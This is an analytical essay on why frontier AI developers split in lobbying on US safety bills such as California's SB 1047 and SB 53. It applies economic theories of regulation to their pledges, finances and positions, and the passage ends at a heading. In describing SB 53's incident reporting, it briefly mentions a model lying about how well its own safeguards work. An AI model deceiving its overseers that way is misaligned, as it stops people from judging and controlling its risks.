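# What AI developers' split lobbying on safety laws reveals about their rivalry

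## The companies, the bills and the joint statements

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, the American ones have signed several joint statements publicly pledging to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and share what they learn about risks. Since 2024, legislators in several US states, and more recently in Congress, have drafted bills that would make parts of those pledges compulsory. The companies have lobbied for opposite things on these bills.

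The first clear split came in California in 2024, over a safety bill called SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, who controls xAI, backed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. All five companies had signed the same pledge at a summit in Seoul that May. The governor vetoed the bill. A narrower successor, SB 53, followed in 2025, and Anthropic endorsed it outright. In the press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office of Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, presented SB 53 as a codification of voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

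That description comes from the bill's sponsor, who had an interest in presenting it that way. If it is roughly right, a developer that opposed the bill was opposing a requirement to do what it had already promised, and presumably objected to the enforcement. But a company may also accept a norm and still think a particular statute is badly drafted, or want one federal rule instead of fifty state ones. The splits between developers may reveal commercial rivalry (a developer's interest in taking business from a competitor) that the joint statements hide, or they may result from different business models, beliefs about risk, or concern for reputation.

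### Six developers

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and keeps their weights closed. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times that of a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Customers paying by usage supplied 80% of that, and more than 1,900 of them had each spent at least $1 million over twelve months, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Five customers account for about a quarter of revenue, and nearly half of all revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds of Anthropic's November listing at $81.3 billion, and the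 company's market value briefly passed $2 trillion.

In its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed a legal fight with the Department of War and a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It also warned that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover and, as Franzen noted, that some of its contracts with outside model evaluators leave it with uncapped liability for certain claims. Many employees joined for the safety mission, and Nolan found that Anthropic warned investors it could lose people who came to think the company was not living up to it. Supporting safety laws therefore has a commercial use for Anthropic even where the belief behind it is sincere, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell conviction from commercial interest.

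According to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of November 2026 and annualized revenue of about $50 billion, nearly 20% short of its target. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, has a fast-growing advertising business, and expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Its president, Greg Brockman, has told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of user numbers. Most of its models are closed, but in August 2025 it released two with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. As the maker of a mass consumer product, it faces lawsuits from families over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, and from newspapers and authors over copyright.

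OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly compete for the same business customers, so their lobbying split is hard to explain by saying that Anthropic sells to businesses and OpenAI to consumers. That description was fair in 2024, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put consumer subscriptions at about three quarters of revenue. By November 2026, Brockman was attributing most of OpenAI's revenue to business customers, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, so OpenAI has been moving into its rival's strongest market. OpenAI's revenue has also grown. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described a rise of nearly 50%, with enterprise products among the causes. If rivalry drives the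 lobbying split between the two companies, the split should have widened as they pursued the same customers.

For Google, AI is one line of business among many. Its parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but releases its smaller Gemma models openly. It has been in court over antitrust for years, with federal judges ruling against it on both search and advertising technology, and it has built up a large lobbying staff. It also owns a stake in Anthropic.

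Microsoft sells mostly to businesses, through its cloud and office software, and had revenue of about $280 billion in the year to June 2025. It trains some models of its own and has released small ones with open weights, but its larger interest is in other developers' models. It held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright have named Microsoft as a co-defendant. Microsoft would be hurt a little by a law that hurt either developer, but roughly unaffected by one that favored one developer over the other.

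Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and 3.64 billion people used its apps on an average day in September. In the same quarter, Meta took a charge of $9.89 billion to settle litigation with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Few companies have had such expensive experience of the officials who would enforce most state AI laws. Meta was also the largest American champion of open weights, through its Llama models, until Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it released. In the results that Meta (2026) published in October, Zuckerberg called a new model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model". He was promoting a product, but taken literally, his description means that Meta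 signed frontier safety pledges and fought frontier safety laws for two years before it had a frontier model.

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It is now SpaceXAI, part of his rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which includes it in a segment called "Super Intelligence". Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of SpaceX's total. That figure covers the chatbot Grok, the social network X and computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google, so it is a poor measure of Grok's sales. SpaceXAI's leading models are closed, but it has released the weights of some older ones. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualized images of real people that users had made with Grok.

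These six companies are one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders as well as competitors. Anthropic rents computers from Musk and sells through Google, which owns part of Anthropic. These ties make it harder to explain the lobbying simply as each firm trying to damage the others.

### What the bills require

The contents of frontier safety bills vary less than the arguments about them suggest. Most bills define the companies they cover by how much computation they used to train a model, and often by annual revenue too, so that start-ups and universities are not covered.

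The core requirement is a published safety plan that describes how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds one. The developer faces penalties if it departs from the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic's plan under SB 53, the first from a major developer. The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the model, as well as mitigations and incident response. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, these include cases where a developer catches a model lying about how well its own safeguards work, if the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Whistleblower protections cover employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the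 law.

The provisions described so far mostly require disclosure, and a company that already publishes a safety plan can comply at fairly low cost. Audits and liability rules have larger financial stakes. An outside auditor, who needs access to internal records, checks whether the developer followed its own plan or the law, while an independent evaluator tests the models or the safety measures themselves. Liability rules determine who pays when a model contributes to harm. A bill can increase a developer's exposure by creating a new duty of care, or reduce it by protecting companies that follow the rules. SB 53 allows the state attorney general to seek civil penalties for breaches of the act but creates no new liability for harm.

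The same clause can burden some firms much more than others. A firm's liability grows with its number of users and with the money it has available to pay a judgment. A duty to keep control of a model after release is manageable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but may be impossible for one that publishes the weights, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

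Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. A federal AI law could set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Congress could also forbid state rules without replacing them. A company's call for "one national standard" is therefore unclear unless the company explains what the standard would contain and what would happen to state laws in the meantime.

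### How a position becomes visible

Companies do much of their lobbying in private meetings, where they comment on drafts and propose wording, and these discussions rarely become public. The public evidence comes from several sources of uneven quality.

A letter to a bill's author or to the governor is the most informative record of a position, because it gives reasons and is signed. A registered position, the stance that a company or trade group formally files on a bill, is shorter but harder to make vague. In California, committee staff list these positions in the analysis they write before a hearing, and the usual forms include "support", "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". A company can use a conditional position such as "support if amended" to improve a bill or to strip out its substance, and only the amendments show which. In Illinois, anyone can register for or against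 a bill before a committee by filing an online form called a witness slip. Legislators can also question people who testify at hearings, and sometimes get an answer that the letter left out.

Trade associations make it harder to tell where each company stands. Google and Meta, for example, have long been members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. When such a group opposes a bill, its members benefit from the opposition without having signed anything. A member that says nothing about the bill may agree with the group, disagree with it or be neutral.

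Federal lobbying disclosures list the bills a company worked on and how much it spent that quarter, but not whether it supported or opposed the bills. Donations sometimes show a company's position more clearly, especially those to super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

### The joint pledges, 2023 to 2025

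On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which Musk had unveiled nine days earlier, did not take part. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find flaws before release, to share information on risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to report publicly on what each major model could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and no agency was responsible for checking compliance. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so on paper they had accepted that law would take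 over.

Some of the promises required little change, since the larger labs already tested their models this way. The promise to mark AI output is a better test of what the companies would give up. It left out text, and in August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text but had held it back. In a company survey, nearly a third of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. Google's conduct in 2025 showed how weak the reporting promise was. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published the safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. The delay drew criticism but had no other consequences.

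Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024; xAI stayed out. Members pay for the Forum's staff, and together with several philanthropists they put a little over $10 million into a research fund, a small sum compared with what any member spends on training. In March 2025 the members also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This commits them to more than funding, because a company that reports a weakness in its own model reveals it to competitors.

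The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, went furthest. All six developers described above signed. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February, naming the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. A company that withheld a model to keep that last promise could lose a whole product generation to a rival.

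But each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body judged whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google published its own a few days before the summit, so the promise to publish meant almost no new work for these three. Meta and Microsoft produced theirs in time for the Paris summit. xAI issued a draft and said it would finish it in three months, but took about six. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. Neither company would commit to keeping its safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. That is a fair argument for a law, which would bind the rivals too, and it makes opposition to such laws harder to explain by cost alone.

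In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, and both published their results in August. Anthropic's team found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse than it would have liked, and that the reasoning model o3 behaved better. OpenAI's team found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more often and got more wrong. Neither company was obliged to repeat the exercise, but each let a direct competitor publish unflattering findings about its products, which the earlier pledges had not involved.

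Around the time of the joint tests, Anthropic still cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

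## What a lobbying position can show about a company's motives

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what an actor wants from what it chooses instead of from what it says. A shopper who keeps buying tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea, whatever she says about coffee. This is an appealing way to read AI developers' lobbying, because signing a joint statement costs a company little, while a safety law could cost it a good deal. When companies that signed the same pledge divide over a bill, the split therefore looks like better evidence of what each one wants than the pledge does.

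Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938. His Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), recalls that the theory of consumer demand had by then become nearly circular. Economists assumed that people maximize their satisfaction, but could explain satisfaction only by saying that people would not have acted as they did unless it satisfied them. Samuelson wanted claims about prices and purchases that data could refute. One such claim is that a shopper who picks basket A when she could have afforded basket B will not pick B later, when she can still afford A. If she does, she is not following a fixed ranking of the two.

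Samuelson also suggested defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely declined to do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that they could not have done so, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Two developers may fear a catastrophe equally and still disagree about a bill, because one expects it to prevent catastrophes and the other expects it to only add paperwork.

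Lobbying is also much harder to interpret than shopping. Shoppers make thousands of purchases at changing prices, whereas the developers have taken positions on a handful of bills that differ in many clauses at once. A company also doesn't decide whether a bill becomes law, so if it expects a veto, it can support the bill without expecting to have to comply with it. The position is usually a compromise among founders, lawyers, investors and staff, who may have different reasons for it. At most, a position shows that the reasons on one side outweighed those on the other.

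### Why firms ask for regulation

Economists have doubted for over fifty years that a company's support for rules that cost it money is a sign of sincerity. In 1971 Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He expected politically powerful industries to want control over entry more than cash subsidies, which newcomers would soon arrive to share. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine.

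Stigler's main test used the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucking. If the railroads had influenced the limits, the limits should have been tightest where rail journeys were short and trucks competed hardest. Across 48 states, Stigler found that limits were indeed looser where rail hauls were longer, and also where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which road quality had no clear effect. A legislature that only wanted to protect its highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the evidence shows that private interests influenced the limits alongside a public one.

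This line of thought became known as regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Even an admiring essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which even rules with real benefits for health or safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that US regulators require far more easily than small innovators can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Critics who have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture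 could therefore be right about who gains commercially from a law, but that would not settle whether the law is a good one.

Frontier AI bills fit Stigler's account of entry only loosely, because their thresholds exempt start-ups until they grow. His account of substitutes fits better. Developers that sell access to closed models compete with open-weight models, so a legal duty that publishers of open weights could not meet would help the closed developers, much as limits on trucks helped the railroads. But the duty would benefit one part of the industry at the expense of another, and Stigler wrote mostly about industries acting as a whole.

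An alliance between people with opposite motives can also pass a law. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how both groups gained from laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists wanted less drinking and campaigned openly for the laws, while bootleggers wanted the bars' customers. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Support for a Sunday closing law does not show which group a supporter belongs to. An AI developer could have both motives, fearing its own technology and expecting to profit from the rules. Bootleggers' support for the law does not weaken the Baptists' case against drinking.

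### Raising rivals' costs

A company is raising rivals' costs when it supports a rule that burdens it because the rule burdens its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out of the market. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the firm can raise its price or take a larger share. The paper lists government regulation and product standards among the possible tools, and notes that a mandatory standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

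They work out when the strategy pays for a dominant firm that faces many small competitors. If the rule leaves demand for the product unchanged, the condition is:

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)) > ΔAC

ΔMC is the increase in the competitors' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ, while ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price and εₛ measures how strongly competitors do. The left side is how much the price would rise if the dominant firm kept its output the same. Suppose the firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The left side is then half of ΔMC, so the dominant firm profits from the rule only if the rule raises the competitors' marginal cost by more than twice as much as it raises the firm's own average cost.

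A safety plan that an AI bill requires developers to publish costs a developer about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A larger developer therefore spends less on it per customer, but the plan hardly changes any developer's cost of serving one more. It gives competitors little reason to raise prices, so it would help a larger developer mainly by forcing others out or keeping them from entering. Liability grows with use, so it could shift business between developers much more directly.

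The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from climate policy. Kennard's 2020 paper *The Enemy of My Enemy* models two firms that sell the same product and try to influence a policymaker with campaign contributions. Stricter regulation raises both firms' unit costs, but it also moves customers toward the firm whose costs rise less. That firm gains overall only if its compliance cost per unit is less than half its rival's. In a market with five firms, all subject to the law, Kennard's general condition requires a compliance cost only a fifth below the average of the other four. If two foreign competitors outside the law's reach join the market, the firm's cost must be about 43% below that same average. An AI developer that worries about Chinese competitors would therefore have less to gain from a law that bound only American developers.

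Kennard tested the argument on a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, which passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The full sample included 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries, but missing data reduced the two main regressions to 2,722 and 531 observations. A firm counted as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would hurt a firm's competitors, Kennard calculated the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity, or in areas with coal reserves. When that share was one standard deviation above the mean, the firm's probability of supporting the bill was about 70% higher than the base rate. The firm's own location had no significant effect.

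Alcoa and Noranda, two aluminum producers, illustrate the pattern. Alcoa, which ran most of its smelters on hydroelectric power, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Noranda, whose only smelter depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

Kennard calls the estimates purely correlational, and location is a crude measure of what a law would cost. The definition of support also makes motives hard to separate, because it easily includes firms that wanted good publicity and excludes those that lobbied for the bill quietly. The study did not measure what executives believed about the climate. Its results make it fairly likely that competitors' costs influence which firms support regulation, but Alcoa's managers could have both believed in the bill and expected to profit from it.

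### Doing more than the law requires

Some companies go beyond what the law requires, as several AI developers did with their early safety frameworks. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains how this can be a way of asking for regulation. A government would like to require a cleaner technology if it is cheap, but fears that it is expensive. An efficient firm could say that the technology is cheap, but the government would have no reason to believe it, because the firm would gain from the rule either way. So the firm adopts the technology early, at a loss, to show that the cost is bearable. The government then requires it of everyone, and the firm recovers its loss at the expense of its less efficient rival.

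In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, requiring a cleaner technology raises the efficient firm's profit by 27% and cuts its rival's by 86%. The old technology costs both firms nothing, while the cleaner one costs the efficient firm 1/8 per unit and its rival 3/8, on a scale where 1 is the most any buyer would pay for the product. As in Kennard's model, the efficient firm gains because its cost is less than half its rival's.

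The strategy works only if the government is unwilling to regulate based on what it already knows, the rule is worth having only when compliance is cheap, and the firm cares enough about future profits to accept an early loss. A firm that cares a great deal about future profits may adopt the technology early even when the cost is high, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

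Denicolò also considers two rival explanations for doing more than the law requires. A company may want to please customers, or it may hope to convince the government that no law is necessary. A company trying to prevent a law should not then lobby for one. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its new standard on it, while the industry's trade association opposed the regulations. DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, left an industry alliance and lobbied for tighter limits on those chemicals. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their frameworks early but took different sides on SB 1047, so early publication alone does not show whether a company wants a law or wants to avoid one.

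### A rule for support

It helps to put the possible motives into one simple rule. A company supports a bill if

−c + g + hL + v + r > 0

where c is what the bill costs the company itself, and g is the profit it expects from business won from rivals. L is the rivals' total loss, and h is the weight the company puts on that loss for its own sake, which is zero for a company with no hostility. The value the company puts on the lower risk of harm is v, and r is what it gains in reputation, including with its own staff. All the terms are in the same unit, say millions of dollars, although v and r are much harder to estimate than the others.

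Suppose a bill would cost a company 10. If the company expects the bill to bring it business worth 15, and nothing else matters to it, it expects a net gain of 5 and supports the bill without any hostility toward rivals or concern for safety. If it expects business worth only 3, it needs another reason to support the bill. The table gives three reasons that would explain its support equally well.

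| What tips the balance | c | g | hL | v | r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business won from rivals | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Hostility (h = 0.3, L = 33) | 10 | 3 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | +2.9 |
| Concern about risk | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | +2.9 |
| Reputation | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | +2.9 |

In the hostile case, rivals lose 33 and the company gains only 3 of that, perhaps because the customers go elsewhere or stop buying. A company with h = 0 would ignore the other 30, but it would give the same support if it valued the reduction in risk at more than 7. An outsider who sees only the position cannot tell this company from the hostile one.

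Opposition is just as ambiguous. If nothing else counts, a company that values the lower risk at 30 will oppose a bill that costs it 50, and one that values it at 12 will support a bill that costs it 10, even though the opponent cares more about safety. Beliefs matter too, because v depends on both how bad the company thinks a catastrophe would be and how much it expects the bill to help. Suppose two companies would each give 1,000 to avoid a catastrophe. If one expects the bill to cut the probability by one percentage point, its v is 10, and if the other expects a cut of a fifth of a point, its v is 2. If the bill costs each of them 5, the first will support it and the second will oppose it, though they care equally about the outcome.

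The rule also assumes that the alternative to the bill is no law. A company that expects a stricter law costing 25 saves 15 by backing a milder one that costs 10, if the milder law prevents the stricter one. The company might then present itself as a supporter of regulation even though it would have preferred no law.

### Rivalry, enmity and distrust

People who say that the developers' lobbying is about rivalry may mean several things. One is commercial rivalry, which enters the rule as g. Another is enmity, a term from a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this model, in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A team gets a utility of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if any project ends in disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team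 does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity makes the race more dangerous, because a team that badly wants to beat the others will accept more risk to do it. Suppose there are two teams, and capabilities and precautions matter about equally to who wins. If neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from one half to zero. If everyone's capabilities are public, the same reduction lowers it from two thirds to about 42%. These numbers depend on a very simple model, but they show why it would matter if the developers really were hostile to one another.

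Armstrong and his co-authors define e as everything a team loses when another team wins, including money. Separating the motives behind a lobbying position requires counting lost profit as commercial rivalry. Enmity, which h measures in the support rule, is then how much a developer minds another developer winning, apart from lost profit. If a bill would hurt a competitor but send that competitor's customers to a third company, enmity gives a developer a reason to support it, but commercial rivalry does not.

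A developer may distrust a competitor without bearing it ill will, simply doubting that it will take precautions or keep its promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust as a way to reduce enmity, but their model has no separate term for distrust. In the support rule, distrust raises v, because binding a careless competitor reduces risk more than binding a careful one. A distrustful developer should want outside auditors to check everyone, including itself, and should lose interest in a bill that exempts the competitor it worries about. A hostile developer, by contrast, would welcome a penalty that hurt the competitor even if it made nobody safer.

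Anthropic and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Fear of losing customers would explain this, as would doubt about the competitors' caution, and neither explanation requires hostility.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Four explanations of the lobbying split follow from the terms of the rule. A developer may be seeking a competitive advantage, in which case its position depends mainly on g and perhaps partly on hL. It may be protecting its business model, in which case its position depends on c, as when a company that publishes open weights opposes a duty to control models after release. It may be acting on its beliefs about risk, which can lead it to support a bill or, if it thinks the bill would make AI less safe, to oppose it. Or it may be managing its reputation with customers, staff, investors or officials. The table shows what each explanation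 predicts.

| Explanation | Amendments the company seeks | Positions that cost it money | Private conduct | When its costs change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | Keeps clauses that hurt rivals more, resists exemptions for them | Only if rivals lose enough business to it | Presses hardest on clauses that affect rivals | Follows its costs relative to rivals' |
| Business model | Removes clauses that burden its own products, for every company if necessary | None | Raises the same objections as in public | Follows its own costs |
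| Conviction | Keeps clauses it thinks reduce risk, including those that bind it | Some, even when few people notice | Matches its public position | Changes little without new evidence about risk |
| Reputation | Keeps visible promises, weakens obscure provisions | Small ones that attract attention | Weaker than its public position | Follows the audience it wants to please |

Amendments are probably the most useful evidence, because they show which part of a bill a company would give something up to change. A company could seek to delete a clause that burdens it for any motive, including conviction if the clause is badly written. Its response to an exemption for a competitor reveals more. A company that is only protecting its business model can accept the exemption as long as its own burden also disappears. A company that wants an advantage should resist it, and so should one that distrusts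 the competitor. If the company also accepts strict checks on itself, distrust is the better explanation.

A company that takes a lobbying position at a financial loss may be making an investment rather than acting from conviction. In Denicolò's model, the firm takes a loss early and recovers it once the law is in place. Since many of Anthropic's employees joined for its safety mission, supporting a bill that raises its compliance costs may still save it money on recruitment. The timing of a company's spending helps a little in telling these motives apart. In Kennard's model, supporters' contributions shrink to nothing as the policymaker's own interest in regulation disappears, while opponents keep paying. The profit motive in that model therefore doesn't explain why a company would keep spending money to support a bill with almost no chance of passing, although the company may be buying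 a reputation.

Differences between a company's public and private conduct would be the clearest sign of a reputational motive. They are hard to find because so much lobbying is private. The evidence that does surface usually comes from leaked drafts, emails or legislators with their own reasons for talking. With so little evidence available, finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that a company's public and private conduct match.

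Changes of position are easier to observe. Kennard recounts that the Colorado utility Xcel Energy opposed a state renewable energy standard in 2004, then found that the standard hurt its competitors' old gas plants much more than it hurt Xcel. By 2007 it had joined a campaign for a stricter one. In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue that research on business and climate policy has been too static, and set out to explain how firms move from opposition to support over several rounds of lawmaking. The AI developers have also been through several rounds, and their businesses have changed during that time. Meta has become more cautious about releasing weights, so if its business model explains its lobbying, its objections to rules on open models should have softened.

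Low compliance costs are the hardest evidence to interpret, because they can result from sincere concern about safety. A developer that hired safety researchers years ago because it feared its own models can now meet a testing requirement cheaply, and the requirement may give it an advantage over competitors that did not. Its support would then closely fit the theory that companies lobby to raise rivals' costs, even if no one at the company had planned to gain that advantage. The company's position is more revealing on clauses where those early investments don't help, such as liability that grows with its own sales.

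## California's SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 combined duties that several developers had already taken on voluntarily, such as writing a safety plan, with audits and liabilities that none had accepted. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly between February and August 2024, so a company's position can be understood only in light of the version it was responding to.

### The bill as introduced and as passed

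Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed the center's one-sentence 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and estimated that such a model would cost over $100 million. By June, a model had to exceed both the computing threshold and $100 million in cost to be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in its June analysis of the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier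 Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill would therefore have applied only to later models. It had no revenue threshold, so Anthropic and xAI, both fairly small companies then, would have had the same duties as Google.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and misuse, and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure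 or serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The definition also covered other harms of similar gravity. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

From January 2026, the bill would have required an annual independent audit of each developer's compliance and made the developer publish a redacted report. In earlier versions, outside audits were optional until the Assembly committee proposed in June to make them compulsory from 2028.

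The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages, which the bill did not cap. The attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation, even before any harm had occurred.

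### Which companies would have paid most

The written protocol would have been easier for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had safety frameworks, than for Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which did not yet have them.

Separately, the bill would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's computing. Google and Microsoft run such businesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI were their customers. The fines would have mattered little to Google or Microsoft, since they started at $50,000 and could not exceed $10 million for related violations.

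Liability would have most affected OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot, and Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models. The bill's treatment of open weights changed considerably during the year.

An early version of SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" to include copies and modified versions of a model on any computer that its developer or a cluster operator controlled. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build a shutdown function into their models and would be liable for uses they could not control. The Assembly committee's amendments excluded modified versions outside the developer's control. The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to models that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies of Llama on other people's computers.

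Modified models were a harder problem for Meta. A developer had to take reasonable care that versions derived from its model posed no unreasonable risk. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model, and, in the final text, also spent more than $10 million. The committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so much retraining. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The committee compared these with OpenAI's guidance, which implied that training on about 200,000 more tokens, or one part in 65 million, could start to change a model's behavior. OpenAI could monitor and refuse retraining on its own servers, but Meta could not do the same for Llama.

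The final wording also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it counts a lightly retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which would exclude most of the cheap modifications that worried people. Nobody can know how a court would have read it, and a company's lawyers could not have relied on the generous reading.

### Anthropic's July letter

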